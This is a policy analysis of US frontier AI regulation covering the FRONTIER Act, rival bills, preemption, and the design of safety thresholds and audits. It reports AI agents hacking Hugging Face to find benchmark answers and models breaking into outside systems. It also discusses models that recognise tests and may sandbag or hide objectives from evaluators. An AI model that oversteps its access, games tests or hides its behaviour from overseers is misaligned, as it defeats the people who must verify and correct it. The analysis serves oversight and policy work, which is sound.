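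The best argument for self-policing is speed. The companies signed within three months of the Hugging Face hack and are due to have outside auditors by the end of the year, whereas the Illinois audits start in 2028. The companies also know where their own controls are weak, and a federal rule written in August might have required the wrong controls.

In May, before the Accord, more than 60 of Trump's supporters, including his former adviser Steve Bannon, asked him to have the government test and approve powerful models before release. Kahn cites a poll, published by the Future of Life Institute, in which 79% of Republican voters favoured government testing and 87% wanted the government to be able to block a model that threatened national security. The institute campaigns on the dangers of AI, so the exact figures deserve some caution, but the majorities are large.

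Critics can also point out that, under self-policing, Anthropic's models broke into outside systems even though its safety framework scored highest of the 12 that Stelling and colleagues graded in 2025. In the Accord's favour, Anthropic disclosed the incidents itself, and an outside auditor might have spotted the faulty test environments sooner. That makes the audits worth having, but it does not explain why a company that fails one should face no consequence, or why a developer that never signed should avoid the audit altogether.

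The administration could fix part of this without Congress by publishing the framework's definitions and asking the companies to publish their auditors' findings. Only Congress could apply the same duties to every developer, and several bills there would require government review before release.

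## The FRONTIER Act and rival bills in the US Congress

The leading bill in Congress is the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face hack. It would make the largest developers hire government-licensed assessors to judge whether they control catastrophic risk well enough. It would also let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model in an emergency, but it would not require government review before release.

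### Three tiers of developer

The *FRONTIER Act* bill (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) sorts developers into tiers by computation, revenue and spending. Developers in each tier must also meet the duties of the tiers below it.

| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report with each new model; report critical incidents within 72 hours |
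| Large | Frontier developers with more than $50m in revenue and at least $1bn in AI development spending over three years | Publish a safety framework and follow it; hire an outside auditor every year; register with the government |
| Very large | Frontier developers with more than $5bn in revenue and at least $10bn in such spending over three years | Retain a licensed assessor, who reports at least every six months |

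A developer has to meet both financial tests to move up a tier. A laboratory that spent $12bn in three years but earned only $40m would stay in the lowest tier. If it also did not release its models, it would have to do little more than report incidents to the government.

The bill's duty to report incidents is broader than the one in California's SB 53. It covers any loss of control of a frontier model, whereas SB 53 covers a loss of control only if somebody dies or is injured. Under the bill, OpenAI would therefore probably have had to report the Hugging Face hack within 72 hours.

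A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would have 180 days to write minimum requirements for safety frameworks. This is the biggest improvement on the state laws, which let a company comply with a framework as weak as it likes. The Under Secretary could, for example, set a minimum number of participants for trials that measure how much a model helps novices. The annual audit closely resembles the Illinois one but would be more useful, because the auditor would check the company against a framework with some minimum content.

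According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, frameworks must conform to the minimum requirements, but the bill's drafting does not fully ensure this. The part of the bill that lists what a framework must contain does not mention the requirements, and the penalty of up to $1m a day covers only breaches of that part. A developer could therefore argue that it may ignore the minimum requirements without being fined. Adding one sentence to the bill would fix this.

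### Thresholds that can only rise

The Under Secretary may raise the thresholds for computation, revenue and spending but may not lower them. Yet the bill also requires the Under Secretary to set them so that they cover every developer whose work presents catastrophic risk, taking improvements in algorithms into account.

Better algorithms are a reason to lower the computation threshold, as Anderljung and colleagues suggested in 2023. Under this bill, however, only a new act of Congress could lower it.

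Brundage and colleagues warn against tying a law to one way of using computation. Developers now also improve models through reinforcement learning and by letting a finished model compute for longer before it answers. The bill counts the computation used for reinforcement learning towards the threshold, but not the computation a finished model uses to answer.

Congress could let the Under Secretary lower the computation threshold without much risk to startups, because the spending test already protects them. The costly duties begin only at $1bn. A threshold that cannot fall does reassure startups that no future regulator will bring them under the bill. Representative Scott Franklin, a Republican co-sponsor, praised the bill in Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) for sparing small innovators "unnecessary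 federal red tape".

### Applying the test of acceptable mitigation

The licensed assessor must judge whether a very large developer achieves "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines this as enough mitigation to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of each.

Suppose an assessor applies the test to a model worth $40bn a year to its users. The main danger is that it helps somebody start a pandemic that kills a million people. At $10m a life, the loss would be $10tn.

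The assessor also needs a probability. Trials suggest that the model doubles a novice's chance of success, which the assessor guesses is one in a million without it. If 1,000 people try each year, the model adds a one-in-1,000 chance of a pandemic, or an expected loss of $10bn. The verdict changes with the assumptions:

| What the assessor assumes | Yearly benefit | Expected yearly loss | Verdict |
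|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 people try | $40bn | $10bn | Acceptable |
| 10,000 people try | $40bn | $100bn | Not acceptable |
| 10,000 people try, and safeguards stop 90% of them | $40bn | $10bn | Acceptable |
| 1,000 people try, and $36bn of the benefit would have come from rival models anyway | $4bn | $10bn | Not acceptable |

A trial can estimate how much the model helps, but nobody can measure how many people will try. The bill also does not specify whether to subtract the benefits that rival models would provide. But a developer cannot excuse its model's risks by pointing out that other AI models give out the same information.

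A more basic problem is that the test compares total benefits with total losses. In the first row, the benefits exceed the loss even without safeguards, so the developer could argue that it needs none. Yet safeguards that stopped 90% of attempts would save $9bn a year and would be well worth $1bn. A court applying the negligence rule would normally ask whether a precaution was worth its cost, but under the bill's test the developer of a useful enough model can skip a precaution that is.

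The FDA also weighs benefits against risks, but the patient who takes a drug gets most of the benefit and faces most of the risk. With an AI model, the users get the benefits, while the people who would die in the pandemic may never have used it.

No state law requires anyone to judge whether a developer's safeguards are good enough, and an absolute limit on catastrophic risk would need an agreement that does not exist. The bill requires the Under Secretary to write minimum requirements for assessments. These requirements could set the assumptions that assessments use and mandate any safeguard that saves more than it costs.

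Failing the test would not automatically take a model off the market. The developer would have 14 days to tell the assessor how it will respond to the recommendations, and the assessor would then give an opinion on whether the response is adequate. The bill sets penalties for refusing access or misleading the regulator, but not for failing the test. The licensing regulations must cover when corrective action is mandatory, so they might require it after a failed test.

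### Licensed assessors and who pays them

The bill calls the assessors independent verification organisations. To get a licence, an applicant must submit its methods and its staff's qualifications, and the Under Secretary must find that it is independent of the AI industry and that every part of its plan is adequate. The Under Secretary must revoke the licence if, among other things:

- the plan was materially misleading, or the assessor departs from it in a way that impairs its work;
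- the assessor loses its independence from the industry;
- new technology makes its methods obsolete;
- a model that it verified turns out to lack acceptable mitigation.

An assessor can avoid the last of these by showing that it reported the problem and recommended an adequate correction that the developer failed to make. This gives assessors good reason to report what they find, but may also tempt them to pad their reports with recommendations.

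The developer still chooses its assessor, and presumably pays it. The bill forbids fees that depend on the result of the annual audit, but it leaves licensed assessors' conflicts of interest to later regulations. The bill itself does not stop a developer from replacing a strict assessor with a more lenient one. The regulator would still have the strict assessor's reports, because assessors must send each report to the government and the developer at the same time.

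Brundage and colleagues think that banning fees that depend on an audit's result is necessary but not enough, because an auditor who wants to be hired again still has a reason to please the client. They compare this risk to the "rubber stamping" in financial auditing before the 2008 crisis. Their paper also lists other possible payers, including insurers, a fund run by a regulator, and an industry-wide levy. They recommend none of these yet because there is little evidence on how well they work, but they call for progress by the end of 2026.

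The paper also proposes that lead auditors hold no shares in the company they audit, that staff wait before moving between auditors and developers, and that a body like the one that inspects American accounting firms oversee the auditors. The Under Secretary would partly fill that oversight role.

One of these safeguards would be hard to apply. In other industries, an auditor's independence comes into question once a single client provides more than 10% or 15% of its fees. To stay under 15%, an assessor would need at least seven clients of equal size, but Franklin describes the companies the bill targets as a "handful". An assessor could take on other work, but the field is small. Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that organisations dedicated to testing frontier AI for safety employed only a few hundred people.

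A levy looks like the best way to stop developers from choosing their own assessors while still having them pay for the assessments. The bill already charges large developers a registration fee, so Congress could add that cost to the fee and let the Under Secretary assign the assessors.

Payment matters more because the bill protects assessors from lawsuits. If an assessed model causes a catastrophe, victims could sue the assessor only for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, and would have to prove it by clear and convincing evidence. There is a case for this protection, since one judgment could bankrupt any assessor and few would enter the business without it. But it leaves assessors with the threat of losing their licence as their main reason to be careful.

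### Emergency orders

An assessor who finds an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use, whichever tier its developer is in. A provisional order would normally come after the developer has had a chance to fix the problem, and would last up to 45 days. A final order would need a written finding and last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only with a new finding. Violations could cost $10m a day, and wilful ones could bring up to ten years in prison.

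Courts could review a final order, but they could review a provisional one only on constitutional grounds. The trigger is also broad. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one, and a catastrophic risk as any foreseeable and material risk of a disaster, so a Secretary could claim that nearly any dangerous model qualifies.

However, the procedure would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. If it had been law in spring 2026, the White House would have found it harder to limit access to Anthropic's Mythos without a published rule.

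### The rival bills

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) on the same day as the FRONTIER Act. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), companies would have to keep the ability to shut their systems down, and the Department of Homeland Security could order them to do so after an incident. The bill covers systems that cost more than $100m in computing to train and earned at least $500m in the previous year. Defying an emergency order could cost $20m a day.

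The Kill Switch Act would probably not have covered the Hugging Face hack. It applies only to incidents that happen outside structured testing and involve systems offered to other people. OpenAI's agents started inside a test and used a model that the company had not released.

The American AI Security Act would make NSA review of frontier models mandatory, removing the most obvious weakness of Trump's June order, which lets developers decline. But mandatory review achieves little unless officials can act on an alarming result, and the NSA's expertise in cyber operations would be of limited use against biological weapons.

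Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed the most far-reaching bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, in September 2026. The magazine Reason reported in November that it would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with listed "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Reason objected that the ban would criminalise today's AI. Any ban on precursors faces this difficulty, because it has to apply before the dangerous system exists, and traits that appear early may already be present in useful products. In November Casar prioritised a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.

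Anthropic had been circulating its own draft bill confidentially in Congress until Politico published it on 16 October. The Next Web reported that month that under the draft, evaluators would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill before Congress. It would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that it would rewrite it.

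The criticism is strongest on licences, because an evaluator with no licence to lose risks less by being lenient. The court requirement is easier to defend, because it would protect a developer from a Commerce Secretary who acted for political reasons. But a judge might need weeks to understand the evidence, and a dangerous model could cause harm in that time.

### The fight over state laws

Preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law, has been more contentious in Congress than any safety duty. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. An attempt to attach preemption to the annual defence bill also failed, according to Roll Call's *What to watch from Trump’s national AI standard* (2026). Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a centre-right think tank, told Roll Call the main objection had been that "you can't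 preempt something with nothing".

President Trump then tried to act without Congress. His order of 11 December 2025 created a Justice Department task force to sue states over their AI laws and denied some federal broadband money to states with "onerous" AI laws. Alan Butler, head of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, replied that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). He is right that the order itself cannot do so. Government lawyers can only ask a court to find that a state law conflicts with the Constitution or an existing federal law.

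Pressure can weaken or stop state AI legislation without a court ruling, though. Colorado replaced its AI law with a milder one before a court decided suits by xAI and the Justice Department. In Utah, a Republican's frontier AI bill died in the state senate after the White House called it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

Obernolte and Trahan's first draft, the Great American AI Act of June 2026, offered federal safety rules in exchange for a three-year freeze on state laws about how companies develop AI. In a letter, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states opposed the freeze. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but thought it would do more harm than good because it would displace so much state law.

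The FRONTIER Act is narrower. As introduced, it would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for outside audits, incident reporting and transparency about catastrophic risk. States would keep their general laws, their protections for children and their rules for businesses that use AI. Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the kind the bill targets.

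In most respects, people in those states would get stricter rules than they have now, but their states could no longer tighten them, and the clause has no expiry date. The clause protects every AI developer, while the federal duties begin at 10^26 operations. If better algorithms made a model below that threshold dangerous, the Under Secretary could not bring it under the federal law, and no state could require its developer to publish a framework or hire an auditor.

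The clause might not block a tougher kind of state law. A ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models, like the one in California's vetoed SB 1047, might survive because it is not a rule about transparency, audits or reporting.

On 19 November Trahan published a new outline that turns the clause into a federal floor, which would override only state laws less protective than the federal one. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that the full text had not appeared by the end of the month. That text will need to specify who compares the laws, and how. A state law might, for example, require incident reports within 24 hours but cover fewer kinds of incident, making it stricter than the federal law on one point and weaker on another.

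The industry wants one national rulebook because developers sell the same model in every state. If federal law set only a floor, a developer selling nationwide would in practice have to meet the strictest state's rules, which could change every year. The three existing state laws are nearly identical, so the concern is mainly about future laws. It is a reasonable concern, since states introduced 1,134 AI bills in 2025 and enacted 131.

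The industry's estimate of the cost is much less persuasive. The Computer & Communications Industry Association calculated that preemption would save the federal government about $600bn by 2035. About $561bn of that is extra tax revenue that the association expects from faster adoption of AI, based on its own assumptions. The estimate is also for preempting state AI laws in general, so it is of little use for judging a clause aimed at three laws on catastrophic risk.

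A federal floor is the better choice while the federal rules are untested, especially if the regulator cannot lower the thresholds. Congress could remove most of the duplicated paperwork by having every state accept the same incident report and audit, while still letting states require more.

### After the midterms

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) puts their majorities at 259 to 173 or better in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. Neither the FRONTIER Act nor the Kill Switch Act had become law by early December, and both will lapse when the present Congress ends on 3 January unless it passes them first. Lieu, whom House Democrats have elected to their fourth-highest post, wants the Kill Switch Act passed before then. He is also drafting a bill on testing, auditing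 and disclosure, and would reject any bill that stops states from going further.

Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that Trahan may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. Besides the floor, the new version would expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit requirements for recursive self-improvement.

Losing Obernolte could hurt Democrats' chances of passing a bill. Most bills need 60 votes to pass the Senate, so Democrats would need at least four Republicans there. They would also need the signature of President Trump, whose administration asked Congress in March for a "minimally burdensome national standard". Overriding a veto with every member voting would take the votes of about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate.

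## Performance rules, process rules and capability thresholds compared

Most of the regimes that govern aircraft, medicines and AI use more than one form of standard. They also differ in whom they cover, who checks compliance and what happens after a failure.

| Regime | What it mainly fixes | What triggers it | Who checks | What failure costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US aircraft | A result for equipment, a process for software | A new or changed design | The FAA, partly through the manufacturer's staff | No certificate |
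| US medicines | A result, shown in trials | A plan to test or sell a drug | The FDA | No approval |
| British driverless vehicles | A result: as safe as a careful and competent driver | Driving with nobody monitoring | The transport secretary | No authorisation |
| NIST framework | A process | Nothing, because it is voluntary | The user | No penalty |
| EU high-risk AI | Mostly a process | Intended use, such as hiring | Usually the maker | Up to €15m or 3% of turnover |
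| EU duties for the most advanced models | A process | 10^25 operations, or designation | The provider, outside evaluators and the AI Office | Up to €15m or 3% of turnover; withdrawal in serious cases |
| Chinese chatbots | A result (90% of answers free of listed risks), and a design for labels | A public service that could sway opinion | The developer or a hired tester, then the regulator | No launch |
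| California, New York and Illinois | A process that the developer writes | 10^26 operations, plus $500m in revenue for most duties | Attorneys general, and auditors in Illinois from 2028 | Up to $1m, or $3m for repeat violations in New York and Illinois |
| Trump's June 2026 order | Government access before release | A score on a classified hacking benchmark | The NSA | No penalty |
| White House Accord | A process | A company's signature | Auditors the company hires | No penalty |
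| FRONTIER Act (a bill) | A process, and a judgement that benefits outweigh catastrophic risk | 10^26 operations, then revenue and spending | Auditors, licensed assessors and the Commerce Department | Up to $1m a day; suspension in an emergency |

Most rules that require a specific result apply to products with a single purpose, such as an aircraft part, a medicine or a car. China's chatbot standard is the exception, and it works by counting one kind of failure. The penalties also differ. An aircraft maker that fails to meet the standard cannot sell its aircraft, whereas an AI developer that breaks its own safety framework in California risks a fine of up to $1m.

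### Performance rules depend on the test

A performance rule that limits exhaust lets a car maker change the fuel mixture, make the car lighter or fit a filter, and switch to a cheaper method as soon as someone invents one. The Regulatory Review's *What Volkswagen Reveals about the Limits of Performance-Based Regulation* notes that the Clinton, Bush and Obama administrations all told agencies to prefer such rules. It says their main weakness is that the regulator has to be able to monitor the result.

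In the 1990s the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) limited emissions from heavy truck engines and checked them in a laboratory by averaging results from more than a dozen combinations of speed and load. *The Challenges of Performance-Based Regulation*, by Coglianese and Nash, describes how manufacturers programmed their engines to meet the limits under test conditions, then switch to a more fuel-efficient but dirtier mode after some time on the open road. The trucks emitted more than a million extra tons of nitrogen oxides, which may have contributed to over 4,100 early deaths. The EPA sued in 1998, and the manufacturers agreed to pay $83m. They never accepted that they had cheated, and their engines had passed the EPA's test.

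For nearly seven years, Volkswagen cheated on emissions tests for its diesel cars, which emitted more than 40 times the legal limit on the road. Regulators had already seen the same kind of cheating with trucks, but they found out about Volkswagen only because a small non-profit group paid a university researcher to test two of the cars on the road.

A test can also mislead when everyone is honest. American regulators first tested air bags with dummies the size of an average man. Manufacturers designed air bags for that dummy, and the bags killed many children and smaller adults in otherwise minor crashes. Regulators now require tests with dummies of several sizes.

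New Zealand's performance-based building rules contributed to a different kind of failure, in which up to nearly 90,000 buildings leaked and grew mouldy. A rule that a wall must keep out rain is sensible, but an inspector cannot easily check it on the day the builder finishes, because a slow leak may take years to show. A regulator judging whether an AI model will help cause a rare disaster has the same problem.

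### Models that recognise a test

Volkswagen's engineers had to write software to detect when a car was being tested in a laboratory, but AI models increasingly recognise tests without anyone intending it. Bengio and colleagues found that models are also exploiting loopholes in tests more often. OpenAI's agents went further and hacked Hugging Face to try to find the answers to a benchmark.

This makes ordinary results hard to interpret. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) describes trials in which Anthropic measured how much its models helped people with laboratory protocols relevant to biological weapons. People scored 1.82 times as high with Claude Opus 4 as without it, and 1.97 times as high with Opus 4.5, just short of the warning level of 2 that Anthropic had set in advance. The next model, Opus 4.6, helped slightly less than Opus 4.5. The scores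 alone do not show whether it was really worse at the task, the trials were too small to tell the models apart, or the model recognised the trial and held back.

Seth and Sankarapu (2026) make this a general argument in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*. If a model has a hidden objective but behaves well whenever it suspects a test, its answers will look exactly like those of a model without a hidden objective, so we cannot tell the two apart from their answers, however many are clean.

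Before testing a new model, a regulator might think there is a 10% chance that it has a hidden objective. If the tests would expose such an objective half the time, a clean result lowers the chance to about 5%. If the model recognises every test and hides its objective, a clean result leaves the chance at 10%, however many questions the tester asks.

Seth and Sankarapu then compare the access that outside verifiers would need under various laws with the access they usually get. Verifiers mostly see a model's answers and some documents, while evidence about hidden objectives would require examining the model's internal workings. Seth and Sankarapu judge that verifiers could close this gap for the EU's duties on general-purpose models if developers gave them more access, but that the gap under California's SB 53 is too wide for current tools to close.

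Seth and Sankarapu propose adding evidence from inside the model. One method is a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on a model's internal activity. In one experiment they cite, probes caught 95–99% of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. Even at that accuracy, if only 100 answers in a million were deceptive, a probe would wrongly flag about 10,000 honest ones. Seth and Sankarapu accept that these methods are not yet mature enough to close the gap alone.

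The argument is sound for hidden objectives, but it applies less directly to current law than the title suggests. SB 53 requires a company to publish its procedures and follow them, but not to prove that a model has no hidden objective. Seth and Sankarapu say they are comparing what verifiers can check, not what the statute accepts.

They also accept ordinary tests for bias and robustness, and for showing that a model has a particular ability. A test in which a model hacks a network proves that it can, but the tester learns much less if the model fails.

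### Evidence that process rules work

Coglianese has come to favour process rules for AI because they do not need a valid test of the final result. In *Leashes, not guardrails*, Coglianese and Crum (2025) argue that AI products are too varied and change too quickly for uniform design standards or performance tests. They compare process rules to a leash, which leaves room to move but works only while somebody holds it. In 2018 a self-driving test car killed a woman crossing a dark road in Arizona. Coglianese and Crum suggest that an outside reviewer of the company's plan might have asked for more testing at night.

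Some of the best evidence on such rules comes from American factories. In the 1990s, 14 states required plants to review how they used toxic chemicals and to set their own goals and procedures for reducing the risk. The laws did not limit pollution or require a particular technology. Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, compared plants under these laws with plants elsewhere, using records from just over 31,000 plants. Plants under the laws cut toxic releases more, and were more likely to reduce pollution at its source instead of treating it afterwards.

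The direction of this effect is clearer than its size, because the study relied on what plants reported. A plant has to report a chemical only if it handles more than a set amount. Suppose the threshold is 10,000 pounds, and a plant that uses 10,100 pounds releases 1,000 of them. If it cuts its use to 9,900 pounds, its reported releases fall from 1,000 pounds to zero, though its real releases barely change. EPA's *Regulating Pollution Through Information Disclosure*, a progress report on agency-funded research, estimates that up to 40% of Massachusetts's reported decline may come from plants dropping below reporting thresholds. The same thresholds applied in states without planning laws, so this does not overturn Bennear's comparison, but it could inflate the result if the laws prompted plants to drop just below a threshold.

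How well the finding carries over to AI depends on why the plans worked. Massachusetts did not require plants to carry out their plans. The plans probably worked anyway because managers who had to list every chemical found some they were wasting, and using less saved them money. Coglianese and Crum also cite a study that linked compulsory food-safety planning to fewer cases of foodborne illness, which food companies already have commercial reasons to prevent. A company gains no similar commercial benefit from a plan to prevent an engineered pandemic, so this evidence is weakest for the risks that frontier AI laws mainly address.

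The research behind Bennear's study also produced a model of when process rules cost less than the alternatives. The model supports Coglianese and Lazer's view that process rules suit firms that differ greatly and risks that are hard to measure. It adds two conditions, that conventional rules would require the regulator to learn a great deal and that the size of the risk is uncertain.

Frontier AI meets all four conditions, but those conditions also make it hard for an inspector to tell a good plan from a bad one.

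### Process rules as paperwork

A company can comply with a process rule by producing documents. Stelling and colleagues found that most of the 12 company frameworks they graded used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important steps, including pausing development. Such wording makes it hard for an auditor to find that a company broke its commitments.

The main protection is an outside auditor who can see more than the company's documents. Brundage and colleagues worry that audits of AI companies could turn into a "checkbox exercise", and propose four levels of assurance to show how audits differ. At the lower levels the auditor relies heavily on what the company supplies, while at the highest the auditor can rule out serious deception by the company. They recommend the lowest level, which matches the best current practice, for frontier AI in general, and the second level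 soon for the leading developers. The top two are not yet feasible.

Illinois requires an annual audit but does not specify a level of this kind. A legislature could add one without writing any technical rules, which would make it harder for companies to buy the shallowest audit available.

*The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior* notes that closer monitoring may raise or lower the pollution that firms report, depending on whether regulators can verify the reports. Similarly, if AI companies report more incidents after a new law takes effect, that would not necessarily mean the law has failed.

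### Capability thresholds in company frameworks

Most AI developers that publish safety frameworks build them around capability thresholds, and commit to specified safeguards once a test shows that a model has reached one. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, reviewed 12 frameworks in December 2025. Anterola and colleagues report that it found capability thresholds in nine, conditions for halting deployment in nine, and conditions for halting development in eight.

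The thresholds differ a good deal from one company to the next. This is how the frameworks in force in spring 2026 described them, taking the lower level for weapons and cyberattacks where a company had two:

| | Cyberattacks | Biological weapons | Automated AI research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | None | The model significantly helps people with basic technical training to make and use a weapon | AI progress runs at double the expected rate, plausibly because of automation |
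| Google DeepMind | The model helps enough with major attacks to add severe expected harm | The model helps people with low to medium resources, adding severe expected harm | AI progress has accelerated substantially from historical rates |
| OpenAI | The model removes bottlenecks, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets | The model gives novices meaningful help to create known threats | A generation of progress takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |

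The thresholds differ partly because the companies measure different things. OpenAI's threshold for cyberattacks depends on what the model can do, while Google DeepMind's depends on how much harm would follow. A model could therefore cross OpenAI's threshold but not Google DeepMind's if its developer thought few attackers would get hold of it. The companies also rely on private tests and have given little justification for the levels they chose.

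Capability thresholds can produce odd results. In April 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed all 32 steps of a simulated attack on a corporate network in two of ten attempts. Anthropic's Mythos Preview did so in six of ten. OpenAI treated its model as having crossed a threshold and added safeguards. Mythos Preview crossed no threshold because Anthropic had removed cyberattacks from its thresholds two months earlier.

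Anthropic limited Mythos to selected partners despite the missing threshold. But it made that choice case by case, and a rival with no threshold could have chosen differently without breaking any commitment.

Companies have their own reasons to want common safety levels. Anthropic calls safety a collective action problem, and Google DeepMind says its safeguards will protect society only if other developers provide similar protection.

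### Deriving a common threshold

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* tries to turn the companies' wording into minimum levels that outsiders could check. Its method is easiest to follow for automated AI research, where the danger is that AI systems speed up AI development and leave less time to prepare for each new ability.

Anthropic's threshold is progress at twice the normal rate for a year, which yields twelve extra months of progress. OpenAI's is five times the normal rate for "several months". If "several" means three, that is fifteen months of progress in three, which is also twelve extra months. Google DeepMind gives no figure, so its threshold is compatible with either. Anterola and colleagues choose OpenAI's version because it is harder to reach, so all three companies should be willing to accept it. Their common threshold is progress at no less than five times the normal rate for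 at least three months.

To measure progress they use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI benchmarks into one score. They then ask whether Anthropic's Mythos Preview crossed the threshold:

| Models compared | Gain on the index | Days between releases | Points per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus to Claude 3.7 Sonnet (the trend) | 16 | 357 | 16.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to Mythos Preview | 16 | 134 | 43.6 |

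Anthropic's models gained as much in 134 days as they had earlier gained in 357, so progress was 2.66 times the trend. Mythos scored 161, short of the score of about 175 it needed to cross the threshold of 5.

The calculation is transparent, but its trend comes from only two models, and Anterola and colleagues read the scores off a chart in an Anthropic document. A company could also delay a release to lower its apparent speed.

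A larger flaw in the threshold is that a developer whose models improved at four times the trend for five years would never cross it. Even the pace of Mythos, if it lasted a year, would meet the speed requirement in Anthropic's threshold, which is only double the trend. A better rule would trigger when a developer made twelve months more progress than the trend predicts in any twelve-month period. That would catch both short bursts and long accelerations, although OpenAI would have to accept a stricter threshold than the one it wrote for itself.

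For cyberattacks, Anterola and colleagues propose that safeguards should begin when a model can complete the 32-step attack at all within a fixed computing limit. No model managed this before 2026, so the threshold is easy to defend. To avoid depending on one lucky attempt, they require the lower end of the confidence interval for the success rate to be above zero.

This requirement does not have its intended effect. Under the specified method, a single success in ten attempts puts the lower end of the confidence interval at about 0.25%, so one success always triggers the rule. The chance of triggering it therefore depends heavily on the number of attempts. A model that succeeds 5% of the time has a 40% chance of at least one success in ten attempts and a 92% chance in fifty. Requiring fifty attempts and at least two or three successes could fix the rule.

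They could not derive a common threshold for biological weapons. Researchers can calibrate a model of cyberattacks against breach reports and known software flaws, but there have been almost no sophisticated biological attacks to learn from. No independently validated test covers every stage from planning to release. The companies' wording is more similar on biological weapons than on hacking, so the obstacle to a shared biological threshold is the lack of an adequate measurement.

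### Compute as a stand-in

A compute threshold avoids these difficulties, but it weakens each year as better algorithms let developers reach the same ability with less computation. The newest figure for the speed of this improvement is in Anthropic's April 2026 policy, which assumes, for illustration, that efficiency triples each year and that developers also triple the computation they use. *Certified Safe* projects that the cost of reaching a given ability would fall from $150m to $1m in four years, or by a factor of about 3.5 a year. This is close to Anthropic's efficiency figure, given that cheaper chips also lower the cost.

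On Anthropic's figures, a threshold of 10^26 operations ages like this:

| Years after the law is written | Operations needed to match a model that took 10^26 at the start | Operations used by a leading model that started at 10^26 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 3 × 10^26 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 9 × 10^26 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 2.7 × 10^27 |

After two years, a developer could match the original model with about a ninth of the computation and stay well outside the law's scope. Slightly later, the computation needed would also fall below the EU's threshold of 10^25. If efficiency only doubled each year, matching the model after two years would take 2.5 × 10^25, so the threshold would become outdated more slowly.

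Meanwhile the leading models would move far above the threshold, and more developers would cross it with models that were no longer exceptional. Raising the threshold, the only change the FRONTIER Act would let the regulator make, would exempt those developers but also exempt more dangerous models.

A count of training operations also leaves out the computing that a finished model does before it answers. Anterola and colleagues cite tests on the same simulated network in which a model, without further training, performed up to 59% better when given ten times as much text to work through. The gains showed no sign of levelling off.

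Compute still works well for deciding which developers have to run the tests. Suppose a set of capability tests costs $500,000 and a training run at 10^25 operations costs $20m. A developer that had to test a harmless model would spend an extra 2.5% of the cost of the run, whereas a dangerous model that escaped testing could do far more damage. That is a reason to set the threshold low and attach only cheap duties to it.

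### Spending, revenue and track record

Legislators have begun to set thresholds by the size of the developer as well as the size of the model. The FRONTIER Act would reserve its most burdensome duties for companies that spend billions on AI development, and the state laws impose most of theirs on companies with revenue above $500m.

A spending threshold holds up better than a compute threshold when algorithms improve. A leading developer that finds a more efficient method will normally train a better model with the same budget, so it stays above the threshold. A spending threshold also covers everything a company builds, including small, specialised models that no compute threshold would catch, and accountants already know how to check spending. But it would miss a cheap dangerous model from a small laboratory, or a model that somebody copied and retrained for a few thousand dollars.

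A developer's revenue has little to do with how dangerous its models are, since a laboratory with no customers can build a model as dangerous as one from a company with millions of them. Revenue does indicate whether a firm can afford an auditor, which is a sensible reason to exempt startups from expensive paperwork but not from reporting a model that has escaped its test environment.

Coglianese and Crum suggest another trigger, a record of past problems, comparing it to the stronger leash people expect on a dog that has been aggressive. If a developer's training method has produced models that leak private data, a regulator might demand more frequent monitoring or insist on approving the company's plan. AI laws make little use of this trigger. It would be easy to apply after an incident such as the Hugging Face hack, but it would give companies a reason to hide incidents unless the law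 punished concealment more severely than the incident.

Any fixed threshold gives firms a reason to stay just below it, as the Massachusetts plants may have done. A developer planning a run of 1.05 × 10^26 operations could stop at 9.9 × 10^25 with almost no loss in the model's capability. Avoidance is harder when a law has two triggers and applies to any developer that meets either one. The FRONTIER Act makes avoidance easier because a developer moves up a tier only if it meets both of the Act's financial tests.

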